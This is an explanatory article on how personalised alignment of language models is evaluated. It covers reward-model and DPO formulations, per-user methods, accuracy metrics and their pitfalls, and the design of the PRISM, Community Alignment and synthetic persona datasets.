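# Evaluating personalised alignment of language models with synthetic personas and human preference data

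## How is a model's fit to one person scored?

Personalised alignment adapts a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to one user's preferences. Ordinary alignment aims at an average, with developers training one model on the combined judgements of many people. The two aims are the same where people agree, as they often do on factual accuracy and basic safety. People agree much less about how long or technical an answer should be, or how it should handle a contested political question.

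Anyone who builds a personalised model has to show that it suits its user better than the single shared model does. That requires a record of who preferred what, and a rule for counting how often a model's scores match the record. The same model can score well above chance under one reasonable counting rule and slightly below chance under another.

### One reward for everybody

The usual record is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a note of which one a user preferred. Comparing two answers is easier than writing a good one, so pairs are fairly easy to collect. But a pair shows only which answer the user preferred, not by how much or why. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) call the missing "why" the problem of preference attribution. A user may have picked an answer for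 its argument or just for its layout.

From many such pairs developers fit a reward model, a network that gives an answer a number meant to predict how much people will like it. The link between the numbers and the choices is nearly always a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change it. Fitting the model means adjusting the network to maximise the probability the formula gives to the choices people made.

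Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward as a training target. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers, sample pairs of answers from it, ask people to choose between them, and fit a reward model to the choices. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to maximise the reward its answers receive, minus a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model it started as. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Without it, the language model can start producing text on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

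Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets to the same place without a separate reward model. Their starting point is that the reinforcement-learning problem has a known best solution. If π_ref is the starting model, the best new model π gives answer y to prompt x a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

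r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is a normalising constant that nobody can afford to compute. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their rewards. It cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on the language model, by raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training as the gains. For evaluation there is a handy side effect: any model trained this way carries an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), so researchers can test it on preference pairs exactly as they would test a reward model.

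Neither recipe takes the user as an input. Both implicitly assume that the probability that A beats B is the same whoever is choosing, which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call preference uniformity in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. A pooled model is a reward model or language model that makes this assumption and is trained on all users' combined preferences, without information about who is asking. Papers also call it a global, vanilla or Bradley–Terry model.

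Suppose 70% of users prefer answer A to answer B, and the rest prefer B. If a model fitted to their pooled choices gives A probability p, the average log-likelihood of those choices is 0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.7. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between A and B is then ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. Because A has the higher score, the pooled model predicts A for everybody, which is wrong for 30% of users. More data from the same population will not reduce this error.

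Li and colleagues prove in general that, for each pair of answers, the fitted probability of preferring one equals its share of the votes. They also prove that the estimate is always further from the minority's true preference than from the majority's, and that the minority's error grows as the majority does. If 70% of people always prefer one answer and 30% always prefer the other, the estimate is off by 0.3 for the majority and 0.7 for the minority. With a 90/10 split, the errors are 0.1 and 0.9. The proof assumes that the reward function can take any value on any answer. A real network shares its weights across prompts, so its estimate presumably reflects votes on similar pairs as well as identical ones, but the direction of the effect should be the same.

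Developers sometimes discard the disagreement even earlier. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the common practice of settling each pair by majority vote before training. In the example, A then wins in every remaining record, so the data no longer fix the reward gap at 0.85 or any other figure.

The 70/30 split could also arise without camps, if each user would pick A seven times out of ten. The pooled model fits both situations with the same gap of 0.85, so it cannot distinguish them. Personalisation could raise accuracy to 100% if there are camps, but could add nothing if everyone is equally undecided. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) points out that Bradley–Terry already allows for inconsistent people but misses consistent people who want different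 things. In the paper's example, one group of users likes detailed answers and the other likes concise ones. The pooled model rates the two as equally good, although neither group does.

Li and colleagues tested the case where users fall into firm camps in a small experiment. They took the ten most active annotators in a dataset of Reddit post summaries and replaced their choices, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. Ordinary DPO trained on the mixed data produced longer summaries than the starting model did. Their personalised variant wrote long summaries for the seven and ended the text immediately for the three, producing empty summaries. Empty output is optimal for someone who always prefers the shorter of two texts, so a method can do perfectly on invented users and still produce useless summaries.

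### Giving the reward a user

A personalised reward model replaces r(x, y) with r(x, y, u), where u is the information the developer has about the user, such as an ID number, some past choices or a written description. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same. In the example, the reward gap between A and B can now be large and positive for one camp and large and negative for the other. The methods differ mainly in how they represent a person and how much they use other people's data to do it.

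The most direct option is to train a separate reward model for each user on that user's preference pairs alone. Dong and colleagues note that, given enough data, this would in theory personalise best, but enough data is hard to get. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) say this usually requires thousands of comparisons per person, whereas Ryan and colleagues plan for users who have supplied 5 to 15.

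Li and colleagues' framework, P-RLHF, shares one model among all users and learns an embedding for each user, a short block of numbers fed to the language model before the prompt. Each embedding is a common part plus a personal offset, so the model has to learn what users have in common only once. A new user with no written profile gets only the common part, so the output is roughly what a pooled model would produce.

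Variational preference learning (VPL), from Poddar and colleagues, computes the user's vector instead of storing it. An encoder network takes a few of the person's labelled pairs and outputs a probability distribution over a latent (hidden) vector z, which the reward model uses to score answers. The model needs a handful of choices from a new user but no further training. The spread of the distribution also shows how uncertain the estimate of the person's preferences is, which helps in choosing the next question to ask.

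*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) uses the psychologist Coombs's idea that each person has an ideal point in a space of possible answers and prefers whichever answer is nearer to it. PAL represents each ideal point as a weighted mixture of a few prototypes shared by the whole population. For a new user, it keeps the prototypes fixed and fits only the weights.

Shared reward bases work in a similar way but with scores in place of distances. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, and Shenfeld and colleagues, whose method goes by PReF, both assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of a few basic rewards. In its simplest form this is

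r = e(x, y) · V · w_u

The vector e(x, y) is a frozen network's numerical summary of the prompt and the answer, typically a few thousand numbers long. The matrix V reduces it to K scores, with K often below 20, and w_u contains the weight user u gives each score. The scores are learned in training rather than defined in advance, so they need not correspond to qualities with names, such as brevity or warmth. For a new user, only the K weights are unknown. PReF estimates them by asking 10 to 20 questions, chosen to reduce the remaining uncertainty fastest.

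A small difference between these two methods has large effects when K is small. LoRe requires the weights to be non-negative and to add up to one, so it cannot use the same basis reward to represent both a user who likes something and a user who dislikes it. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested this restriction on invented users with opposed tastes. With a single basis reward, LoRe predicted 51% of choices, no better than chance, while a version that allowed negative weights predicted 89%. LoRe needed a second basis reward to match that. The paper's own method also splits w_u into a part common to all users and a personal deviation. Setting the deviations to zero turns the personalised model into a pooled one and changes nothing else, which makes the comparison unusually clean.

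Group preference optimisation (GPO) is a form of meta-learning, which means training on many small learning problems so that the next one needs few examples. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) attach a separate transformer, the type of network that language models use, to an existing language model. In each training step, this transformer receives some of one group's preferences and predicts the rest. After training, it can predict a new group's preferences from examples without any change to its weights. Zhao and colleagues built GPO around survey answers from demographic groups and countries, but they also count a single individual as a group.

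The remaining methods describe the user in words. SynthesizeMe, from Ryan and colleagues, uses a language model to guess why a user made each past choice and discards the explanations that led to a wrong prediction. It checks the rest against further choices by the same user, then has the model turn them into a persona, a short description of the user's tastes. The persona goes into the prompt of a language model acting as judge, along with a few of the user's most informative past choices. People can read and dispute the persona, unlike an embedding.

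An even simpler method is to write the prompt from whatever information about the user is available. The prompt may include a profile with the user's age, country and stated wishes, a running list of remembered facts, or the user's raw past choices. Using past choices this way is called in-context learning, because the model adapts to examples in the prompt without training. Dong and colleagues' version retrieves the three past choices whose prompts most resemble the current one. These methods take almost no work to set up, but they depend entirely on how well the language model can infer a person's preferences from a few examples.

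### Right about which pairs?

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs kept out of training in which the model gives the user's preferred answer the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. Only the order of the two scores matters, so a lead of 0.85 counts the same as a lead of 8.5. The highest achievable accuracy in practice is below 100%, because people's choices are not always consistent.

Accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test. PRISM, the dataset that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, contains ratings of chatbot answers by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Ryan and colleagues dropped the PRISM pairs that the user had rated nearly the same, then kept only those on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. The second step makes the test much harder than a random sample would be, so 60% accuracy on one does not predict accuracy on the other. The split between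 training and test data matters too. Someone who ranks four answers to one prompt generates six pairs, and each answer appears in three of them. Eldagla and colleagues therefore hold out whole conversational turns, so that a model cannot do well by memorising answers from the training data.

Accuracy on seen users and accuracy on unseen users measure different things. Chen and colleagues define the first as accuracy on new pairs from people whose other choices were in the training data. The second is accuracy on people who were absent from training, whose preferences the method has to infer from a few examples. Unseen accuracy is the better guide to a deployed product, where new users keep arriving, but the number of examples varies widely. Bose and colleagues allow about four per unseen user on PRISM, nine on a dataset of simulated users and fifty on the Reddit summaries. Dong and colleagues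 try 30, 100 and 300. Unseen accuracy is close to meaningless without the number of examples, and Bose and colleagues sensibly plot one against the other.

These measures test whether a model can rank existing answers. A personalised chatbot has to write new ones, and no dataset records what the user thinks of those. Researchers therefore use the win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. The judge may be the actual user. Shenfeld and colleagues report that people preferred the adapted answers to the default answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o 67% of the time. More often the judge is a simulated user, a language model told to judge as a given person would, and how far to trust it is a separate problem.

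A win rate also depends as much on the opponent as on the model being scored. Li and colleagues' personalised model won 91% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, on average across six simulated users, but 70% against a plain model whose prompt stated what the user liked. How ties are counted matters too. In their PRISM comparison, Li and colleagues count a tie as a win for both sides, so two evenly matched models can each score above 50%. If the models tie a fifth of the time and split the rest evenly, each has a win rate of 60%.

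### Averaging over pairs or over people

Suppose a test set contains one frequent user and four occasional ones, and a model has learned the frequent user's tastes well and the others' badly.

| | Pairs | Correct | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The frequent user | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Each of the four occasional users | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| All pairs together | 120 | 88 | 73% |
| Mean of the five users' accuracies | | | 48% |

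The pair-level average gives every choice the same weight, so the frequent user supplies five sixths of the result and the model looks useful. The user-level average gives every person the same weight, and by that measure the model does slightly worse than chance. The pair-level average is the better choice for a company that wants to know what share of all choices its model will predict, provided that its future traffic resembles the test set. The user-level average is the natural choice for personalised alignment, where the question is whether the model fits the individual people who use it.

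Per-user accuracy is noisy. A user with five test pairs can only score 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, and one lucky guess raises that person's accuracy by 20 points. With many users, the errors largely cancel in the mean, but they make it risky to draw conclusions from any one person's score.

The gap between the two averages depends on how unequal the users' contributions are. In the PRISM test set of Eldagla and colleagues, each user has between 8 and 32 pairs, so the heaviest contributor counts at most four times as much as the lightest, compared with twenty times in the table. Contributions would probably be more unequal in data from ordinary chatbot use, where some people return every day and others use it once.

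The same choice of weights comes up in training, where it is easier to miss. Bose and colleagues divide each user's training loss by the number of pairs that user supplied, so all users have equal influence on the shared basis. Eldagla and colleagues sum the loss over all pairs, which weights users in proportion to their data. A model trained with one weighting and tested with the other is at some disadvantage, so a comparison between two methods should use the same weighting for both.

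Even the user-level mean can hide a poor fit to one person. If nine people are at 75% and a tenth is at 30%, the mean is still 70.5%. Dong and colleagues therefore report accuracy for each user separately. In one dataset they tested, one of the eight simulated users agrees with the majority on only a third of pairs, and a pooled model predicts that user's preferences poorly while its average accuracy still looks fine.

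Li and colleagues report two win rates. The per-sample win rate is the same as the pair-level average. The per-user win rate is the share of users with whom a model won more often than its rival. Margins don't affect it, so a user with whom the model won 51% of comparisons counts the same as one with whom it won every time. If the accuracies in the table were win rates against a rival model, the per-user win rate would be 20%, because the model wins more often with only one user in five. On PRISM, in 62% of samples and for 70% of users, one of Li and colleagues' personalised models beat the answers that participants had originally chosen. The test covered 76 samples from 20 people, so a different result for one person would change the per-user win rate by five percentage points.

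## What do PRISM and other human-annotated datasets record?

Few public datasets record both what real people thought of chatbot answers and who each person was. Of these, researchers on personalised alignment use PRISM the most, so its design affects many results in the field.

### A survey, then six conversations

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies. The participants were born in 75 countries. All filled in a survey in late 2023, and 1,396 then talked to language models. The whole task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour.

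The researchers recruited about 300 people each in the UK and the US, matching both samples to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas that gave each region a similar number of people. The combined sample still skews White, Western and educated, partly because the UK and US samples are large. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset on values in different countries, describes the samples from the other 33 countries as too small for training a model for a particular country.

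In the survey, participants report their demographics and experience with chatbots, and write two free-text answers. In one, they tell an imaginary AI model how to behave, including what they don't want to see. In the other, they describe their values and what matters to them in life. Methods that represent a user in words can take these texts directly as input, and other researchers have built synthetic users from the same profiles.

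Participants also used sliders to rate how important various qualities are in a language model. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89 out of 100, with little spread. Reflecting the user's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. So nearly everyone wants correct and well-written answers, but people disagree a lot about how important it is for a model to share their values.

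Each participant then held six conversations. Two were unguided and could be about anything, two had to be about a topic that mattered to them personally, and two had to be about a topic on which people in their community would disagree. Participants wrote the opening message and saw up to four answers, each from a different model out of a pool of 21. They rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display the number, so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores.

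Participants continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest, with ties broken at random. From the second turn on, they rated two answers from that model, which differed only because language models sample their words with some randomness. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns. Afterwards, participants rated their reasons for choosing the model and wrote a few sentences of feedback. These reasons correlated only weakly with the importance they had given each quality in the survey. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the design of the task may be partly responsible, but the weak correlation is still a reason for caution about any method that relies on what users say they want.

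PRISM instructed all 21 models to answer in 50 words or fewer, so that length would not dominate the ratings and participants would not tire. The final dataset has 8,011 conversations, 27,172 turns and 68,371 rated answers.

### Does one model suit everyone?

The original paper contains three case studies, and all of them bear on how far people differ.

To study what people talk about, Kirk and colleagues grouped the opening messages by similarity, which put 70% of them into 22 topics. The topics depended strongly on the type of conversation. Abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict came up mainly when participants had to pick something controversial, and recipes and travel when they could pick anything. After controlling for conversation type, 11% of the tested associations between identity and topic were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example,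 older people asked more about elections, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region.

Still, people from different backgrounds often asked much the same thing. Among small clusters of similar messages, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw would be. In one cluster, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences differed even within clusters like this one. This suggests that people's tastes differ, but the participants may have been rating answers from different models, which could also explain some of the differences in preference.

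Another case study ranks the 21 models by how often each won against the others. Cohere's Command came first, GPT-4 Turbo fifth and GPT-4 ninth. The researchers also applied this method to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. Compared with that ranking, OpenAI's models did markedly worse in PRISM, and Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did much better. One likely reason is that PRISM has many conversations about values and controversies, while Chatbot Arena has many about coding. Refusals lowered a model's scores, and longer answers and closing questions raised them, but the style and refusal features the researchers tested together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

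The ranking also changed with the group of raters. Llama-2-7B dropped seven places among participants from Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven among those from Africa. I would not rely much on any single such shift, because random samples of 100 participants were already noisy enough to leave the top ten models almost level, and the regional groups are not large.

In the last case study, the researchers examined who loses out when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They drew random groups of 10 to 100 people, let each group pick the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited the wider population. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a poor model, and all-male groups tended to pick models that suited other people less well. In the US sample, the models picked by groups of 100 white participants suited the population as a whole slightly better than those picked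 by representative groups of the same size, but they suited non-white people less well, which the population average alone would not show.

In the same analysis, the most important result for personalisation is that even the most popular model in the US sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared among the four opening answers. Picking at random would give 25%. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. They may well be right, but the 45% figure doesn't establish this. Someone who likes one model's answer about religion may like another's about cooking, so the figure mixes differences between people with differences between questions, as well as inconsistency in people's choices.

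### Turning ratings into pairs

To train or test a reward model on PRISM, researchers have to convert the slider ratings into pairs. If a participant rates four answers 82, 70, 66 and 31, researchers get six pairs and treat the higher-rated answer in each as the preferred one.

These six pairs hold less information than six independent choices. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, the other three results follow. Four answers can be ranked in only 24 ways, compared with 64 possible outcomes for six independent choices. A calculation that treats the pairs as independent will therefore give error bars that are too narrow.

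The conversion also produces most of its pairs from the opening turn. An opening turn with four answers yields six pairs and each later turn yields one, so a conversation of average length produces about eight.

Papers report different sizes for PRISM because they convert it into preference pairs differently. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 19.5 examples per user, which matches taking one pair per turn. Taking all pairs from each turn would give up to 67,000 in total, or about 48 per user. Ryan and colleagues take all pairs, but the starting number they list, 68,371, is PRISM's count of rated answers. After their filtering, the median user has 22 pairs.

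Some pairs are close to ties. In the example, the four-point gap between 70 and 66 could easily be a slip of the hand. Ryan and colleagues drop pairs whose ratings differ by less than 10%. This probably removes more pairs from the later turns, where both answers come from the same model, because Kirk and colleagues report that such answers tend to get similar scores.

Conversion throws away the strength of a preference, which was one of the reasons for using sliders. In return it removes a nuisance, because people use sliders differently. One person rates good answers 90 and bad ones 20, and another rates the same answers 65 and 50. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured how much this matters by taking a pooled reward model's scores and fitting each person's ratings with their own formula:

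rating = slope × reward + offset

The slope captures how widely a person spreads their ratings, and the offset captures how generously they rate. Because each person gave so few ratings, Raj pulled each estimate towards the population average, more strongly where the person's data were noisier. The typical error in predicting a rating fell from 25.5 points with a single slope and offset for everyone to 23.3 with individual ones. Pairwise accuracy did not change, because a positive slope never changes the order of two answers. A method can therefore predict a user's ratings better without learning anything about which answers they prefer.

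The rule for dropping near-ties partly reintroduces the effect of differences in how people use the rating scale. The second person in the example scores a good answer only 15 points above a bad one, so a ten-point threshold would discard many of that person's real preferences. People who score within a narrow range lose more of their pairs than people who use the whole scale.

Code that converts the data can also reveal which answer was preferred. Eldagla and colleagues found that some published code for PRISM stored preferred answers as ordinary text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks. A model trained on those files could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation.

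### What PRISM can't separate

About 22 pairs per user is very little data for learning a person's tastes. Ryan and colleagues order each user's conversations by time and use the first half for training, the next fifth for validation and the rest for testing. The median user then has roughly 11 pairs for training and 7 for testing. The pairs come from about five conversations, so a method may have to infer what someone wants in a recipe from a discussion of immigration.

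More pairs from the same conversation don't seem to help much. The accuracy of Ryan and colleagues' method rose with each additional past choice on Chatbot Arena, but not in the same way on PRISM. They suspect that PRISM users with many pairs had longer conversations about the same few subjects. Dong and colleagues consider PRISM too small to model individual annotators and left it out of their experiments. Kim and colleagues used it but tested only six people, each with more than 50 pairs.

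A deeper problem is that participants wrote their own prompts, so almost every prompt in PRISM has only one rater. This makes it hard to tell whether a choice reflects the person or the question. Suppose people who ask about prayer usually like warm answers, and people who ask about tax usually like dry ones. A pooled model can learn both patterns from the prompts alone and will appear to capture individual preferences. In *PRISM-X*, a follow-up with 530 of the original participants, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that their pooled model may have benefited in this way.

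This makes a null result on PRISM ambiguous. If a personalised model does no better than a pooled one, people's tastes may be alike, or most of their differences may already have been evident from the prompt. A company may not care where the accuracy comes from, since its product always has access to the prompt, but the source matters a great deal for studying whether people want different answers to the same question.

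Nobody in PRISM rated the same set of answers twice, so the data also don't show how often a person would contradict an earlier choice. A model with 65% accuracy has much room to improve if people repeat their choices 95% of the time, but little if they repeat them 70% of the time.

The answers in PRISM come from 2023 models, some of which were weak even then. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the field, takes its running example from PRISM. A participant asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL named Jacob Zuma, who had left office in 2018, while GPT-4 correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa, and the participant preferred GPT-4's answer. A pair like this tests whether a reward model can recognise the better answer, and knowing who the user is doesn't help. Current models make such mistakes much less often, so presumably more of the differences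 between their answers are matters of taste.

The 50-word limit also means that PRISM can show little about people's preferences for length and detail, which are among the most obvious things on which people differ.

### A benchmark of contested pairs

In PersonalRewardBench, Ryan and colleagues try to keep only the pairs on which personal taste could matter. They draw on PRISM and 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, and apply three filters in turn. The table shows what is left after each filter.

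| | PRISM pairs | PRISM users | Chatbot Arena pairs | Chatbot Arena users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least five pairs per user | 52,580 | 1,294 | 10,092 | 1,004 |
| Reasonable people could disagree | 26,663 | 734 | 3,927 | 353 |
| Model judges not unanimous | 16,705 | 720 | 1,338 | 131 |

The paper also gives the final number of PRISM users as 723, which is what its training, validation and test groups add up to.

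Requiring five pairs removes over 90% of Chatbot Arena's users, most of whom visited only briefly. It hardly affects PRISM.

The next filter uses GPT-4o-mini to keep only pairs where reasonable people could disagree about which answer is better. For example, it keeps a request to explain gravity to a five-year-old but removes a request to add two and two. The researchers labelled 100 Chatbot Arena examples by hand to develop the prompt, and the final version's output matched their labels 83% of the time. That is decent, but about one decision in six was wrong, and the filter removes half of the PRISM pairs. They report no separate check on PRISM, where the conversations are quite different.

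The last filter uses five language models as judges. Each is given the two answers in both orders and predicts which one the user preferred. Ryan and colleagues describe the surviving pairs as ones with high disagreement, but the threshold is fairly low, since they drop a pair only if all five judges agree. The filter is meant to remove pairs in which one answer is nonsense or the user seems to have clicked on the wrong answer.

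This filter pushes model judges' scores towards 50% because it removes the easy pairs. It removed 37% of the PRISM pairs that reached it. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, a judge is right on 33 of the 37 unanimous pairs and 32 of the other 63, for a score of 65%. After the filter, it scores 32 out of 63, or 51%. In Ryan and colleagues' tests, Llama models given no information about the user scored between 52% and 54% on the filtered PRISM pairs.

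The effect differs between methods. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the models tested as a judge, was also on the panel that chose the pairs. Reward models trained on human choices were not on the panel, and they may make mistakes on different pairs. Comparing prompted judges with trained reward models on this benchmark is therefore probably unfair to the judges.

Disagreement among models also may not reflect differences in people's tastes. Five judges may split because the answers appeal to different tastes, as the benchmark requires, or because the answers are equally good and the user's choice was nearly random. PRISM has only one rater for nearly every prompt, so nobody can check which explanation is more common. The benchmark is still used, for instance in *P-GenRM* (2026), which proposes a newer kind of personalised reward model.

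### Many labels from a few people

Unlike PRISM, the Reddit TL;DR dataset was not collected for personalisation. It records which of two summaries of a Reddit post each annotator preferred. The release includes the annotators' worker IDs, so researchers can still group the choices by person.

A few annotators did much of the work. Dong and colleagues use the five most active, each of whom provided enough data to train a separate reward model. The annotators also judged many of the same summaries, so different prompts can't explain their disagreements. At least one of the five differed from the others on 49% of the items.

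But the task is narrow. Two people may disagree about a summary because one wants more detail, but they are unlikely to disagree because of their religion or politics. Dong and colleagues also found that a simple majority vote matched each annotator's choices 81% to 87% of the time, so personalisation can't add much. And five people can't represent a population. A method that works for them can learn from plenty of data, but it may not be able to predict a new user's tastes from a handful of choices.

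### Community Alignment

The largest dataset of this kind is Meta's Community Alignment. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) explain that they built it after finding a fault in how the answers in earlier datasets, including PRISM, were produced.

Zhang and colleagues began with a survey of 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as travel tips or help with writing, and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers had written some of the answers to reflect opposite values on two dimensions that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. People in all five countries varied widely on both dimensions, but the 21 language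 models the researchers tested did not. In English, nearly all the models' answers were on the secular and self-expressive side, a range that covered only 41% of the participants.

If all the answers favour the same values, a user with different values can't pick one that reflects their own. Zhang and colleagues tested whether PRISM has this problem. They kept its opening prompts and original answers but replaced the human ratings with the choices of a GPT-4o judge, which always picked the answer closer to one particular value. Then they trained Llama models on those choices. The trained models beat the untrained ones only about half the time, so they had learned almost nothing about the value. When the researchers used more varied answers and changed nothing else, the trained models won roughly 70% to 90% of the time.

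This is good evidence that PRISM's answers differ too little on these two dimensions for a model to learn them. PRISM may still record personal preferences about humour, directness or how much a chatbot hedges, but the experiment discarded the real ratings that would show them.

Zhang and colleagues ask one model to write four answers together that represent diverse values, instead of sampling four answers separately. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because an answer of one type makes another of the same type less likely. With this prompt, 60% of sets of four included an answer with traditional values, compared with 15% under ordinary sampling.

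Community Alignment relies on this method, though not for every answer. In the first turn of each conversation, three of the four answers were written together in this way, and the fourth was a default answer from a Llama model. The choices come from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. (The 15,000 people belong to the survey, although Eldagla and colleagues, among others, attach that number to the dataset.)

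| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 | 5 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| People per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Written reasons | For each conversation | For 44% of comparisons |

A comparison here is one turn, in which the annotator picks the best of four answers. Each turn gives three pairs, matching the chosen answer with each of the others, but doesn't rank the other three. In the subset that Eldagla and colleagues use, which leaves out people with few pairs, the median user has 225 pairs.

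The dataset removes several of PRISM's limits. It has over three times as many comparisons per person, spread over more than four times as many conversations, so it records each person's choices on a wider range of subjects. The answers were designed to differ in the values they express. Most important for personalisation, at least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Their disagreements can't be due to differences in the question, so researchers can measure directly how often people prefer different answers.

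Preference datasets in which several people judge the same prompts existed before Community Alignment, although Zhang and colleagues call it the first. Even leaving aside the Reddit summaries, *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why annotators disagree, had already analysed two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 has three to five annotators for each of its 12,000 pairs. Having ten or more people judge the same prompt, as in Community Alignment, is still a real advance, because with three it is hard to distinguish a minority taste from one careless click.

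Having ten people judge one pair shows how much people differ from each other, but not how consistent each person is. The deliberate variety also makes the answers less typical of a chatbot, so the annotators probably disagree more than ordinary users would when choosing between ordinary answers. Only some of the opening messages are shared prompts, and annotators wrote the other opening messages and all later ones themselves.

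Researchers who want value-laden conversations may prefer the prompts that were not shared across annotators. *PLURAL* uses only the prompts that annotators wrote themselves, because annotators were asked to choose topics that reflected their values. This leaves 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil, but it excludes the prompts that many people answered, so differences between annotators are again confounded with differences in topic.

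## How are synthetic persona datasets built, and what do they assume?

PRISM records few choices per person, and almost no two participants judged the same answers. Many researchers avoid both problems by inventing users. A synthetic persona dataset needs these made-up users and a rule that decides which answer each of them prefers. The rule matters more than the users because it determines what a model has to learn to score well. Some researchers assign preferences to their users directly, while others write a profile and have a language model or a paid annotator infer what such a person would like.

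### Users defined by their tastes

The simplest synthetic personas take one trait from each of several opposed pairs. *Personalized Soups* (Jang et al., 2023) builds eight personas from three pairs of preferences, for short or long answers, simple or expert language, and a friendly or unfriendly tone. In evaluations of this type, GPT-4 typically plays the user, with the persona's preferences stated in its prompt.

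Shenfeld and colleagues, whose method PReF treats a person's reward as a weighted sum of a few basic rewards, built a larger set on the same principle. They took seven pairs of opposite traits, such as verbose and concise or polite and rude, and gave each simulated user two traits from different pairs. This produced 84 users, including one who prefers long, formal answers and another who prefers engaging, confident ones. For each of 100 prompts, GPT-4o wrote two contrasting answers and then chose between them as each user in turn. The researchers presented each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the two choices in case the order had an effect.

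Synthetic users defined by two fixed traits are easy to tell apart but crude. A person who likes concise answers about the weather may want a long one about a diagnosis, but the preferences of these synthetic users don't change with the topic.

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, wanted users whose tastes are harder to put into words. They took ten existing reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary preference data. These models probably agree when one answer is good and the other is bad, but the researchers expected them to differ when all the answers are good. They therefore collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and had eight strong models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, answer each one. An invented user is a set of ten weights:

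R_u(x, y) = w_1 · RM_1(x, y) + … + w_10 · RM_10(x, y)

Here RM_1 to RM_10 are the scores from the reward models. Suppose the prompt asks what to try in Italy, and one answer recommends pizza in Naples while another recommends shopping in Milan. One reward model scores the pizza answer 4 and the shopping answer 1, and another scores them 0 and 5. For a user who weights the first model 0.7 and the second 0.3, pizza gets 2.8 and shopping gets 2.2. For a user with the weights swapped, the scores are 1.2 and 3.8, so that user prefers shopping.

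The weights are random draws from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that add up to one. Its one setting, α, controls how varied the population is. If α is very small, each user puts nearly all the weight on one reward model, so there are only about ten kinds of user. If α is large, everyone has similar weights and wants the same answers. Zollo and colleagues mostly set α to 0.05.

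These users have no age, job or politics, so their preferences can't come from stereotypes about them. They also disagree with each other much more than users made by giving written personas to a single reward model. But all ten reward models are meant to capture what people like in general. Where their scores differ, the cause may be different training data or error, and the resulting preferences may not match those of any real person.

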